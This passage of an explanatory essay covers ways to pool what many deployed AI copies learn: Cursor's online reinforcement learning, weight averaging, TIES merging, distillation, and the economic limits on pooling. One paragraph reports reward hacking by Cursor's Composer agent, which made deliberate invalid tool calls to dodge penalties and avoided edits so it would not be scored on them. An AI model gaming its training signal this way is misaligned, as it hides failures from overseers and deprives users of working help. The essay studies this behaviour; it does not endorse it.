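where s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, π is the probability it gave to doing that, and R is the score. Actions with high scores become more likely. The formula is valid only for actions that the current model took, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh data from users. In September 2025, each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

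The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both changes are relative and programmers worked as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. Programmers probably welcome that, but it is a narrow improvement given that the model had hundreds of millions of requests a day to learn from.

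In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for its programming agent, Composer, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). The company collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into scores, uses these to adjust all the model's weights, and tests whether the result has become worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor reports that when it gave different versions to different users, the improved version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

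Composer also learned two unwanted behaviors. Cursor was discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, for instance when trying to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor responded by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the scoring.

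Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in simulated training, because people who need working code complain. This is convincing for faults that show up within about an hour, when Composer gets its feedback. But an edit that works today and causes a failure next year would still count as a success. Bad habits can also spread unusually fast, since each update reaches every user of the model. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 1,750 versions a year, and its automatic tests would have to catch the faults in each one.

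The signal from users is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of data to make progress. The model can learn a lesson that recurs in thousands of sessions, but the meaning of "stuck" at one hospital would appear in only a few messages among billions of tokens. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would learn from less experience but retain more local knowledge.

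### Averaging weights

Sometimes an operator can't collect the records in one place. Hospitals, for example, might not let payroll tickets leave their own computers. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, dealt with the same problem for photos and messages on people's phones. Their method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

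1. A server sends the current weights to a random selection of devices.
2. Each device trains the model on its own data.
3. Each device sends back its changed weights and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the weights, giving more influence to devices with more data.

The new weights are

w = (n₁/n)w₁ + (n₂/n)w₂ + … + (n_K/n)w_K,

where w₁ to w_K are the weights from the K devices, n₁ to n_K are their numbers of examples, and n is the total. Suppose a weight starts at 1. One hospital trains on 300 tickets and raises it to 1.4, while another trains on 100 tickets and lowers it to 0.6. The new value is 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 1.2.

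If every device takes part and makes one training step on all its data, the averaged weights are exactly what the server would get from one step on all the data together. Merging weights then loses nothing compared with pooling experience. Hinton's account of copies that average their changes describes this case, but it requires the devices to exchange weights after every step. McMahan and colleagues let them take many steps between exchanges, which cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 10 to 100. They also note that sending weights doesn't guarantee privacy, because with some simple models the changes in the weights reveal exactly which words a person typed.

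The longer copies train separately, the less the average of their weights resembles the result of joint training. Suppose the model has a single weight, w, and that copy A's error is 9w²/2 and copy B's is (w − 10)²/2. A's error is lowest at w = 0 and B's at w = 10, but A's grows nine times as fast as w moves away from its best value. Joint training would settle at w = 1, with a total error of 45. If each copy instead trains to the end by itself and the operator then averages once, w is 5 and the total error is 125, because the average counts both copies equally even though A's error is more sensitive to w.

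Copies also need a common starting point. Chance largely determines which unit in a network does which job. One network may use unit 1 for dates and unit 2 for names, while another does the reverse. Both work well, but if their weights are averaged, each unit responds half to dates and half to names. McMahan and colleagues saw this problem when they trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 images, and averaged them. The averaged network did badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full set of images than either network alone.

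A firm that bought a rival could not simply average the two firms' models, because they don't share a starting point as copies of one model do.

### Adding up changes

When copies have a common start, an operator can combine only what each has learned since. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls this difference a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original.

To give the original model several skills at once, the operator adds the task vectors together and scales the sum:

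θ_new = θ_original + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ).

The operator chooses λ by testing a few values. With one task vector and λ at 1, the result is just the fine-tuned model.

Changes that help with one skill can interfere with another. Suppose training for skill A changes three weights by (4, 1, 0.1), and training for skill B changes them by (0.2, −3, 2).

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
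| Change for skill A | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Change for skill B | 0.2 | −3 | 2 |
| Average | 2.1 | −1 | 1.05 |
| Sum, with λ = 1 | 4.2 | −2 | 2.1 |
| TIES merging | 4 | −3 | 2 |

Averaging weakens both skills. The two sets of changes conflict only at weight 2, but averaging also roughly halves the large changes to the other two weights, because each is averaged with a change close to zero.

TIES merging, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) proposed in *TIES-Merging*, tries to protect the large changes:

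1. It sets the smallest changes for each skill to zero. Here it drops the 0.1 and the 0.2, which leaves (4, 1, 0) and (0, −3, 2).
2. It chooses a direction for each weight by comparing the total size of the positive and negative changes. At weight 2, the −3 outweighs the 1, so the direction is negative.
3. It averages only the remaining changes that go in the chosen direction, which gives (4, −3, 2).

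TIES keeps all the large changes at full size but discards skill A's change to weight 2. If skill A depended on that change, the merged model will be worse at it. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping the largest 20% of changes usually preserved a single model's skill, so discarding most of what TIES removes does no harm. But as they merged more models, the changes more often conflicted in direction.

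In tests with T5-Large, a language model from before ChatGPT, separate specialists (copies each trained for one task) averaged 88.8 points. A single model trained on the data for all the tasks averaged 88.1. Combining the specialists' weights into one model gave 76.9 with TIES merging and 59.6 with plain averaging. In these tests, pooling the data worked almost as well as keeping separate specialists and much better than merging their weights, but it required still having the data.

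### Specialists that train too long

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) found in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that better specialists often don't make a better merged model. They used a smaller version of T5 to train specialists for seven language tasks. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the specialists' average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the merged model got worse by at least 2.4 points with every merging method except plain averaging, which gave poor results throughout.

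Horoi and colleagues attribute this to what a model learns late in training. By then, it has learned the common patterns and uses most of the remaining steps to memorize a small number of difficult examples. Merging keeps the easy examples and loses most of the difficult ones. This is a problem for merging experienced workers. Much of what the payroll engineer has learned in five years is exceptions, such as what one customer means by "stuck", and these are probably closer to the difficult examples than to the common patterns.

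More recent results are less consistent. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Amazon researchers Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) merged five specialists based on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights, after training them for up to five times as long as was best for each one on its own. With plain averaging, the longest training lowered the merged model's score by 14 to 23 points. With TIES, some extra training raised it by 2.5 to 8.7 points. Horoi's team had found nearly the opposite. In their study, extra training did not affect plain averaging in fully fine-tuned models, and TIES was among the methods it harmed most. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that TIES may have done better in their study because the models were larger and the trained additions had more capacity. Both studies show that the best specialist is often not the best one to merge, but neither gives a rule that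 an operator could rely on with a new model.

One of the five specialists in the Amazon study had learned to refuse harmful requests. When the largest model was used, merged models made by plain averaging refused at most 25.5% of such requests, while the best one made with the TIES method refused 68.5%. Averaging can weaken safety training along with everything else the copies have learned, so an operator who merges copies would have to test refusals again after each merge.

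### More specialists, larger models and overlapping jobs

A firm with thousands of copies needs to know what happens as the number of merged models grows. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained specialists in nine areas of mathematics, science and programming, and made 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The average error in predicting text followed the formula

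L = L∞ + A/(k + b),

where k is the number of merged specialists, L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited specialists, A sets how much merging more of them can help, and b is a small correction. Five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement that all nine gave, and six gave about 90%. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) similarly reports that the best existing methods stopped improving after at most six models.

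Larger models had lower errors after merging. With all nine specialists, the average error was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for one with 32 billion weights. Larger models predict text better even without merging, so merging doesn't explain all of this difference. But Wang and colleagues also found that larger models usually needed fewer specialists to come close to their lowest error. The choice of merging method also mattered less for larger models. At 32 billion weights and eight specialists, the methods differed by about 2% or less.

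Their explanation of the formula shows why a falling average error can hide the loss of what a single specialist learned. When an operator takes a plain average of k sets of changes, random differences between them cancel out, which gives the term A/k. The average change remains as k grows, so lessons that many specialists share survive. A change that only one specialist made shrinks to 1/k of its size. With nine specialists it keeps 11% of its strength, and with 1,000 copies it would keep 0.1%.

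TIES would keep a large change to a parameter if no other copy changed that parameter in the opposite direction. But with thousands of copies, more changes would conflict, and TIES would discard all the changes in the direction with the smaller total.

Those nine specialists had clearly separate subjects, but models in real organizations often have overlapping or conflicting jobs. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four base models with three to eight billion weights and merged up to 12 publicly available versions of each. Adding task vectors for all 12 raised average accuracy on 16 tests by about 1% over the base model. TIES gained about 0.1%, and one newer method made the model about 5% worse. The 1% gain is more encouraging than it looks because most of the individual versions were worse than the base model.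 With three of the four base models, the merged model also beat the best individual version. However, the gain is still far too small to show that a central model can master all 12 jobs.

The strongest evidence for weight merging comes from specialists that were prepared for it. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) adapts them before merging so that their changes conflict less. On average, models merged from five specialists scored 102.9% of the specialists' own results with a Llama model and 104.6% with a Gemma model. Such averages can hide losses, since a model that scores 130% on two tasks and 85% on three also averages 103%. Still, merging a handful of models with clearly different skills no longer has to reduce overall performance much, if the developer plans for it before training ends.

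### Specialists that teach a central model

In distillation, the central model learns from what the specialists would do, so their weights don't have to be compatible. Patel reports that Beren Millidge has proposed a system of this kind, in which agents that learn continually would do jobs, each with a general ability to think and whatever knowledge its job required. They would then bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would learn from all of them in batches.

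AI developers already use a smaller version of this, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. It works like self-distillation, except that the teachers are separately trained specialists:

1. The developer makes several copies of a model and trains each in one area, such as mathematics or programming.
2. The central model, or student, answers a question, and a label on the question decides which specialist will be its teacher.
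3. The training program compares how likely the student and the teacher were to choose each token in that answer, and brings the student closer to the teacher.

If p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's, the correction depends on

log(q/p).

Suppose the student answers a payroll ticket with "restart", to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher, a payroll specialist, gives 0.05. The value is log(0.05/0.5), about −2.3, so the student becomes less likely to recommend a restart. If the student instead writes "approval", with a probability of 0.1 from the student and 0.8 from the teacher, the value is about +2.1. The student gets corrections on the mistakes it makes, and the teacher doesn't have to write anything.

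The August 2026 report on the language model *Motif 3* describes combining seven specialists this way, with 512 of the student's answers in each update. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar procedure for four areas. Developers could instead train one model in every area at once, but *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) found it hard to get good results across areas that way, though careful balancing might work. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives two reasons for using specialists. Different areas may push the weights in competing directions, and if one model learns the areas one after another, the result may depend on the order.

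Areas of expertise still compete during distillation. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) tested the method on Qwen3.5 models of three sizes and found that a student with several teachers did no better than one taught only by the best specialist. The student with several teachers also gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Feedback on following instructions varied several times as much as feedback on mathematics and so dominated the student's training. Rescaling the feedback helped, mainly because it reduced the influence of the instruction-following teacher. With thousands of teachers, a developer would have to decide how much weight to give each one's feedback, and might not notice when one teacher dominated the others.

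A specialist can also drift too far from the student to teach it well. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures how many of the most likely next tokens a teacher and student have in common. When they share few, the teacher's corrections are harder for the student to use. A common base model therefore helps here too. It also lets developers merge the specialists as well as distill them, as *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes.

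Millidge's proposal goes well beyond these experiments because its specialists would learn from their jobs rather than from training that developers had designed. This requires lasting learning, which current agents mostly lack. The student also improves only on what the questions cover. If no question mentions the hospital with the stuck file, the student never gives an answer about it that the payroll specialist could correct. The developer could use each agent's old tickets as questions, but would need customers' permission, and someone would have to run every specialist to score the answers.

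### The distance from lossless merging

To pass a strict test, Patel's central model would have to do each copy's job at least as well as that copy does. An average score isn't enough, because a gain in one job could offset a loss in another.

Pooling experience comes closest to succeeding when the developer has complete records and clear right answers. The T5 model trained on all the tasks' data scored within a point of the separate specialists, and in a smaller version it did slightly better than they did. Cursor's records are much less informative, because a user's reaction shows whether an edit was welcome but often not why. The company has measured gains from them, but only of a few percent.

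Shared notes let one copy use a fact that another has learned, as long as the fact is written down and found in time. Adding notes leaves the existing ones intact, whereas adding changes to a model's weights can alter the effects of earlier changes. Notes can't convey skills that no copy can describe.

Weight merging is lossless only if the copies combine their changes at every training step, but then they can't become separate workers with their own experience. When copies have trained separately, the best results come from merging about five specially prepared specialists with different skills. Distillation is more flexible and has combined seven specialists, but *Beyond Teacher Assignment* shows that the student model may miss most of one teacher's knowledge. Both methods would have to improve enormously to combine the millions of copies in Patel's firm.

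The hardest knowledge to combine is both unwritten and rare, such as the engineer's sense that one customer's log looks wrong. Notes can't capture it, and pooled training or averaging would give it almost no weight. Distillation might transfer it, but only if the developer knew which questions to ask. A firm could instead leave such knowledge in the copy that has it and send that customer's tickets to that copy, as the payroll firm does with its engineer. If the firm lost the copy, it would lose the knowledge too, unless it had kept a backup.

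## How much pooled experience adds

Suppose developers found a way to combine everything a million copies learned into one model. The model's improvement would depend on how much each copy had learned that was new and useful to the others.

### The first thousand copies and the millionth

Patel expects the gains to shrink as more copies go to work. In December 2025 he wrote that the first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand would learn less. He doubts that consulting has enough rare situations for the millionth agent to be likely to see something very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of copies, which would mean every tenfold increase in copies cut errors by the same proportion.

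Patel didn't suggest an exponent, and there is no established one for agents that learn on the job. As an illustration, suppose that a copy working alone still gets 40% of its tasks wrong after a month, and that N copies that pool a month of work have an error rate of

E = 40% × N^(−0.3).

The 0.3 is close to the 0.28 for training data in the Chinchilla formula, though that formula describes errors in predicting text.

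| Copies that pool their work | Error rate | Average reduction per added copy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.035 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63% | 0.0000044 |

*Illustrative figures.*

The first thousand copies cut the error rate about eightfold, and going from a thousand to a million cuts it about eightfold again. But the second cut takes 999,000 more copies and removes only 4.4 percentage points, so each added copy contributes on average about 8,000 times less than in the first cut. The result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, a thousandfold increase in copies would only halve the error rate, and with 0.5 it would cut it about 32-fold.

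The millionth copy's experience lowers the error rate very little, but a million copies benefit from the improvement. With N copies and an error rate of E, one more copy's experience lowers the error rate by about 0.3E/N. Since all N copies benefit, the total number of failures avoided is proportional to E. If each copy does ten tasks a day, the thousandth copy's experience prevents about one failure a week across the whole group, and the millionth copy's prevents about one every 53 days. The total benefit falls only eightfold, although the reduction in the error rate becomes about 8,000 times smaller. The copies also gain this experience while doing work that was needed anyway, so the operator pays extra only for collecting the records and training on them.

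Rare cases also matter more in some jobs than in consulting. Suppose a copy comes across a certain kind of payroll fraud once in every million days of work, on average. A thousand copies would have about a 31% chance of seeing it in a year, while a million would see it about once a day.

Patel argues that, because of diminishing returns, the first company whose models learn on the job won't leave all the others behind. He adds that earlier advantages of this kind, such as data from chat users, have done very little to reduce competition between AI companies. In the illustration, a company with ten times as many copies as its rival would have half the rival's error rate. That could win it a lot of customers, but the rival would reach the same error rate once it had as much experience.

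### What other sites can teach

The illustration assumes that everything a copy learns is useful to every other copy. Experience at other sites does not add to knowledge that only one site needs. For example, a million copies at other firms would not help the payroll firm's copy learn what one hospital means by "stuck".

Let s be the share of a lone copy's errors that come from gaps in knowledge common to all sites. If there is one copy at each of N sites, pooling reduces only that share:

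E = 40% × [s × N^(−0.3) + (1 − s)].

| Share of errors from gaps in common knowledge (s) | One copy | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 5.0% | 0.63% | 0% |
| 90% | 40% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 4% |
| 50% | 40% | 22.5% | 20.3% | 20% |
| 10% | 40% | 36.5% | 36.1% | 36% |

*Illustrative figures.*

When half of the errors come from local gaps, the first thousand copies bring almost all the benefit of a million. The payroll firm would do better to pool the experience of its own copies. If it has 20, and local knowledge follows the same power law, pooling their experience alone lowers the error rate to 16.3%, because they share both kinds of knowledge. If the firm also pools with the million outside copies, the rate falls to about 8.5%.

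The division between common and local knowledge isn't fixed, though. Hospitals in one country follow the same tax rules, so experience at one helps at the next. A model that has worked at thousands of firms might get better at learning a new one, for instance by asking on its first day which words have a special meaning there. Pooling would then help indirectly with local knowledge, because each copy would learn it faster. Patel expects a true AGI to read a firm's entire message archive and shared files within minutes of arriving.

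### Whether AI can practice inside a data center

An AI company would have less need of experience from millions of deployed copies if its systems could learn most skills in its own data centers. This possibility matters in debates about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems capable of AI research build better successors, and those successors improve on themselves even faster. The research organization Forethought examined whether a lack of data would prevent this, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that it would only slow it down. It describes three kinds of shortage:

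- Quantity: the developer needs more data of a kind it already has, such as more programming exercises of the same difficulty.
- Quality: it needs better examples of a skill that the data already cover, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- Coverage: it needs data about skills that are missing altogether, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

The power law describes how errors fall as more copies do the same job. Even when a company already has a million consultants, the first copies in a new occupation can bring large gains. If a company spread a million copies evenly over a thousand occupations, each occupation would have a thousand copies and its own eightfold reduction in errors.

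Forethought accepts that today's algorithms would need enormous amounts of data to learn every job, but it expects automated researchers to invent one that needs no more examples than a person does. It argues that learning algorithms transfer well between tasks, even though trained networks don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. Similarly, the human way of learning evolved for life on the savanna but also works for string theory. If a thousand people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, four months of recordings would give the new algorithm about 300 years of experience per job to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

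Forethought expects two main delays before that. First, current models learned today's research methods from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code, and none of these exist for a method that an AI has just invented. Second, good training examples become harder to produce once they have to be better than anything human experts can supply. Forethought thinks each delay would slow every stage by about the same proportion, so progress would still speed up. Suppose three successive generations of AI would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months to build without the delays. If each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 12 and 8 months, which is still a speed-up. But if the delays multiplied the build times by 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4, all three generations would take 18 months. The conclusion therefore depends on the proportion staying roughly constant, which Forethought makes plausible but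 can't demonstrate.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects an AI's attempts to improve itself in isolation to fail outside AI research. He argues that the AI would get better and better scores on its developers' tests without getting much better at running a company or designing a drone for a real war. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. People and models both become good at what they practice, and AI companies have hardly any records of most tasks being done. The internet has plenty of advice about raising money for a start-up but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Programming is an exception because the code people leave behind is the work itself.

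Reed thinks better sample efficiency can't help where the relevant data don't exist, and he doubts that simulation can supply them. A simulated market would have to contain the preferences of millions of buyers, but many of those preferences become known only when someone offers the buyers a product. This reasoning extends Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge. Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most skills through slow and expensive deployment across the economy.

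Forethought's recording plan is a good answer to the claim that the data don't exist, since people do most of these jobs every day and companies could start recording them. It is less convincing for work with slow results. Records made over four months contain no complete project that lasted longer, and 300 years of experience gathered from a thousand people at once is not the same as following ten people through 30-year careers. The records also wouldn't show what would have happened if a manager had chosen differently. Forethought expects slower progress with skills specific to one role, because the AI would have to follow the one person who does that job, as an apprentice would.

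The two also disagree about whether automated researchers could recognize a good learning algorithm. Reed doubts it, because they would lack a sufficiently varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought suggests developing the algorithm on some digital tasks and then trying it on very different ones, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialized accounting software and awkward government computer systems. That seems a reasonable test, and AI research also provides real work to test on inside the data center. But chess and Go are weak evidence for transfer to ordinary jobs, because both have exact rules and a clear winner. Reed points out that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on the benchmark SWE-bench.

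Reed's board-game example is somewhat weaker now. In May 2026 he wrote that Claude could discuss Dominion strategy fluently but wasn't great at playing the game. By October, GPT-6 Astra was outscoring the median human in Epoch AI's board-game test after a few practice games. This supports his view that practice matters, but the practice was entirely on a computer. A reader of his essay objected that a model's ability to generalize can improve suddenly after enough training, and that companies could get this training from the industries where AI is easiest to deploy.

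Both sides accept that AI will need records of real work to learn most jobs. They differ mainly about how much and how soon. If Forethought is right, records from about a thousand people would be enough for most jobs, and pooling the experience of a million copies would mainly add rare cases. If Reed is right, the experience of deployed copies would be the main source of new skill. The company with the most copies at work would then have a large advantage, if its customers let it learn from the copies' work.

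### Who is allowed to pool

By default, the provider may not train models on business customers' content. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, include the sentence "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer content covers both what customers submit and what the model answers. Anthropic must also treat it as confidential and, with a few exceptions, destroy it when asked. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bars the company from using customers' content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. That clause was still in place in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

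Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a firm can turn on a setting that lets Anthropic train models on the data the firm submits. The terms also allow for fine-tuning a model on a firm's data solely for that firm's use, which would combine the experience of only the firm's own copies.

The rules for private users are looser. OpenAI's consumer terms allow it to use these users' content to improve its services. According to the clause that ConductAtlas reproduces, Anthropic may train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and even then it can use their feedback and conversations flagged for safety review. Providers can therefore most easily pool experience from individuals asking for help, which includes much less of the daily work inside firms, where most local practice is.

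A firm that wanted to share its data might also lack the right to. OpenAI's agreement makes customers responsible for having all the permissions needed for what they submit, and Anthropic's requires both sides to obey data-privacy law. The payroll firm's tickets contain details of what hospital employees earn, so the firm's own consent might not be enough. A firm can't simply do the pooling itself either, because Anthropic's customers own the model's answers but may not use the service to train a competing model.

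These limits matter less than they appear to, because pooled experience has diminishing returns. If only 5% of the customers behind a million copies agreed to share, the error rate in the first illustration would be about 1.6% with 50,000 copies, compared with 0.63% for the full million. But this assumes that the firms that agree do the same kinds of work as those that refuse. A bank or drug company whose success depends on what it knows has the strongest reason to refuse, and if no similar firm agrees, no other records can replace the missing ones.

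Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs give a reason to expect such refusals to continue in *Transformative AI and Firms*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. They consider an economy in which every firm can use AI systems that surpass people in most fields. (Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist at the time, though OpenAI did not support the work.) They call the unspoken skill copied along with a model's weights "machine-tacit knowledge". Like Patel, they think firms with the same AI may differ mainly in their internal data and the models they train on it. Employees who can add knowledge of their particular firm may also become more valuable.

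Chatterji and colleagues also ask how long firms could keep such knowledge to themselves, since AI systems might work out a competitor's valuable secrets. If so, some knowledge would spread between firms that had not agreed to pool it.

Forethought thinks AI companies could overcome most refusals to share data by paying. A model trained on one firm's data could be useful throughout the economy, so the AI company might offer the firm more than it could ever earn by keeping the data private, perhaps in the AI company's own shares. Forethought overlooks that much of the value would go to customers as lower prices, and the AI company can pay only out of what it collects. It does recognize that managers may want to keep running their own business or hold out for a better price, and that employees may resist training their replacements.

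It has more confidence in exclusive deals, where the AI company fine-tunes a model on a firm's data and lets only that firm use the result. Such deals would probably be attractive, but they solve the problem by giving up pooling between firms. The firm could copy its best AI worker as often as it liked, but the central model Patel describes would learn nothing from it. Reed expects owners of data to have considerable bargaining power. He suggests that AI companies might instead take over and run whole lines of business, so that they would own the records.

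### When every copy learns the same thing

Even with everyone's permission, pooling could reduce what a group eventually knows. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) used a computer simulation to show how this can happen. The paper examines how organizations divide their effort between exploitation, which is using and refining what they already know, and exploration, which is looking for something better.

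In the simulation, reality consists of m facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of n people has a belief about every fact, which may be right, wrong or blank. The organization also has official beliefs, which March calls its code, and these start out blank. Two things happen in each period:

1. Wherever a person disagrees with an official belief, she adopts it with probability p₁.
2. The code learns from the people who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, the official belief changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who agree.

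March simulated 50 people learning 30 facts and ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. Nobody in the simulation can observe reality directly. People can improve their beliefs only by adopting the organization's official ones, and the organization can improve its official beliefs only by copying the best-informed people. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, even if some of the shared beliefs are false.

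The organization learned the most when the code learned quickly from people who adopted it slowly. When people adopted the code quickly, they learned more at first, but the group's final knowledge was lower, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. If people adopt the code's belief with probability p₁ = 0.9 each period, only 0.1% of dissenting beliefs survive three periods (0.1³). At p₁ = 0.1, 73% survive (0.9³), which gives the code more time to pick up the correct ones. A mix of fast and slow learners also did better than a group in which everyone learned at the mix's average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, but the fast learners gained most from it, so nobody had a personal reason to learn slowly.

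March then let people leave, each with probability p₃ per period, and replaced them with newcomers whose beliefs were random. When p₁ was high, moderate turnover improved the official beliefs. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of what they knew was not yet in the official beliefs. Turnover mattered even more when each fact could change with probability p₄. With p₄ at 0.02 and no turnover, the official beliefs improved for a while and then declined to no better than chance, because once everyone agreed, nobody noticed that the world had changed. Beliefs that were all correct when learning stopped would be right about only 56% of the facts after 50 periods. With 10% turnover per period, the official beliefs stayed moderately accurate.

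A developer that trains one model on all the records and then replaces every copy has in effect set p₁ to 1. Its copies also start with the same beliefs, whereas the people in the simulation start with different ones. But copies at work do observe reality, because customers complain when an answer is wrong, so a false belief that they all share need not last forever. The simulation is therefore mainly a warning about questions where feedback is rare or slow, such as whether a quite different approach would have worked better.

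Later studies also show that slower learning isn't always better. Mitomi and Takahashi (2014), in *A Different Conclusion of Mutual Learning Model*, included the very lowest and highest values of p₁, which March had left out, and found that average knowledge peaks at an intermediate rate of adoption. Miller and Martignoni (2016), in *Organizational learning with forgetting*, found limits to the benefits of slow learning when people can forget.

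An operator can also keep its copies different on purpose, in some ways more easily than a company can with its staff. It could leave some copies on an older version, train others on different records, or give a few groups their own notes. Similarly, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* proposes that human organizations might do better if they divided their members into partly isolated groups. A copy has no career to damage by learning slowly, so the conflict March found between personal and group interests needn't arise. The operator can also save old versions and restore them later, whereas a company can't return its staff to how they thought before they came to agree.

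March's paper gives a commercial reason to do this. When many firms compete and only the best result counts, an organization can gain more from variable results than from a higher average. Suppose project scores follow a bell curve and a breakthrough requires a score of 3. If separate projects have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each has about a 0.13% chance of a breakthrough. If pooling raised the average to 0.5 but lowered the standard deviation to 0.7, the typical project would be better, but each project's chance of a breakthrough would fall to about 0.02%.

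When copies are kept apart, each group learns from less experience. If an operator divided a thousand copies into ten separate groups of a hundred, the error rate in the first illustration would be 10% instead of 5%. If it instead pooled 900 and kept only 100 apart, the main group's error rate would be 5.2%, barely higher than with all thousand pooled. Whether the separate hundred found anything worth bringing back to the main group would depend on the job, and on whether the developer kept paying for them during the long periods when they found nothing.
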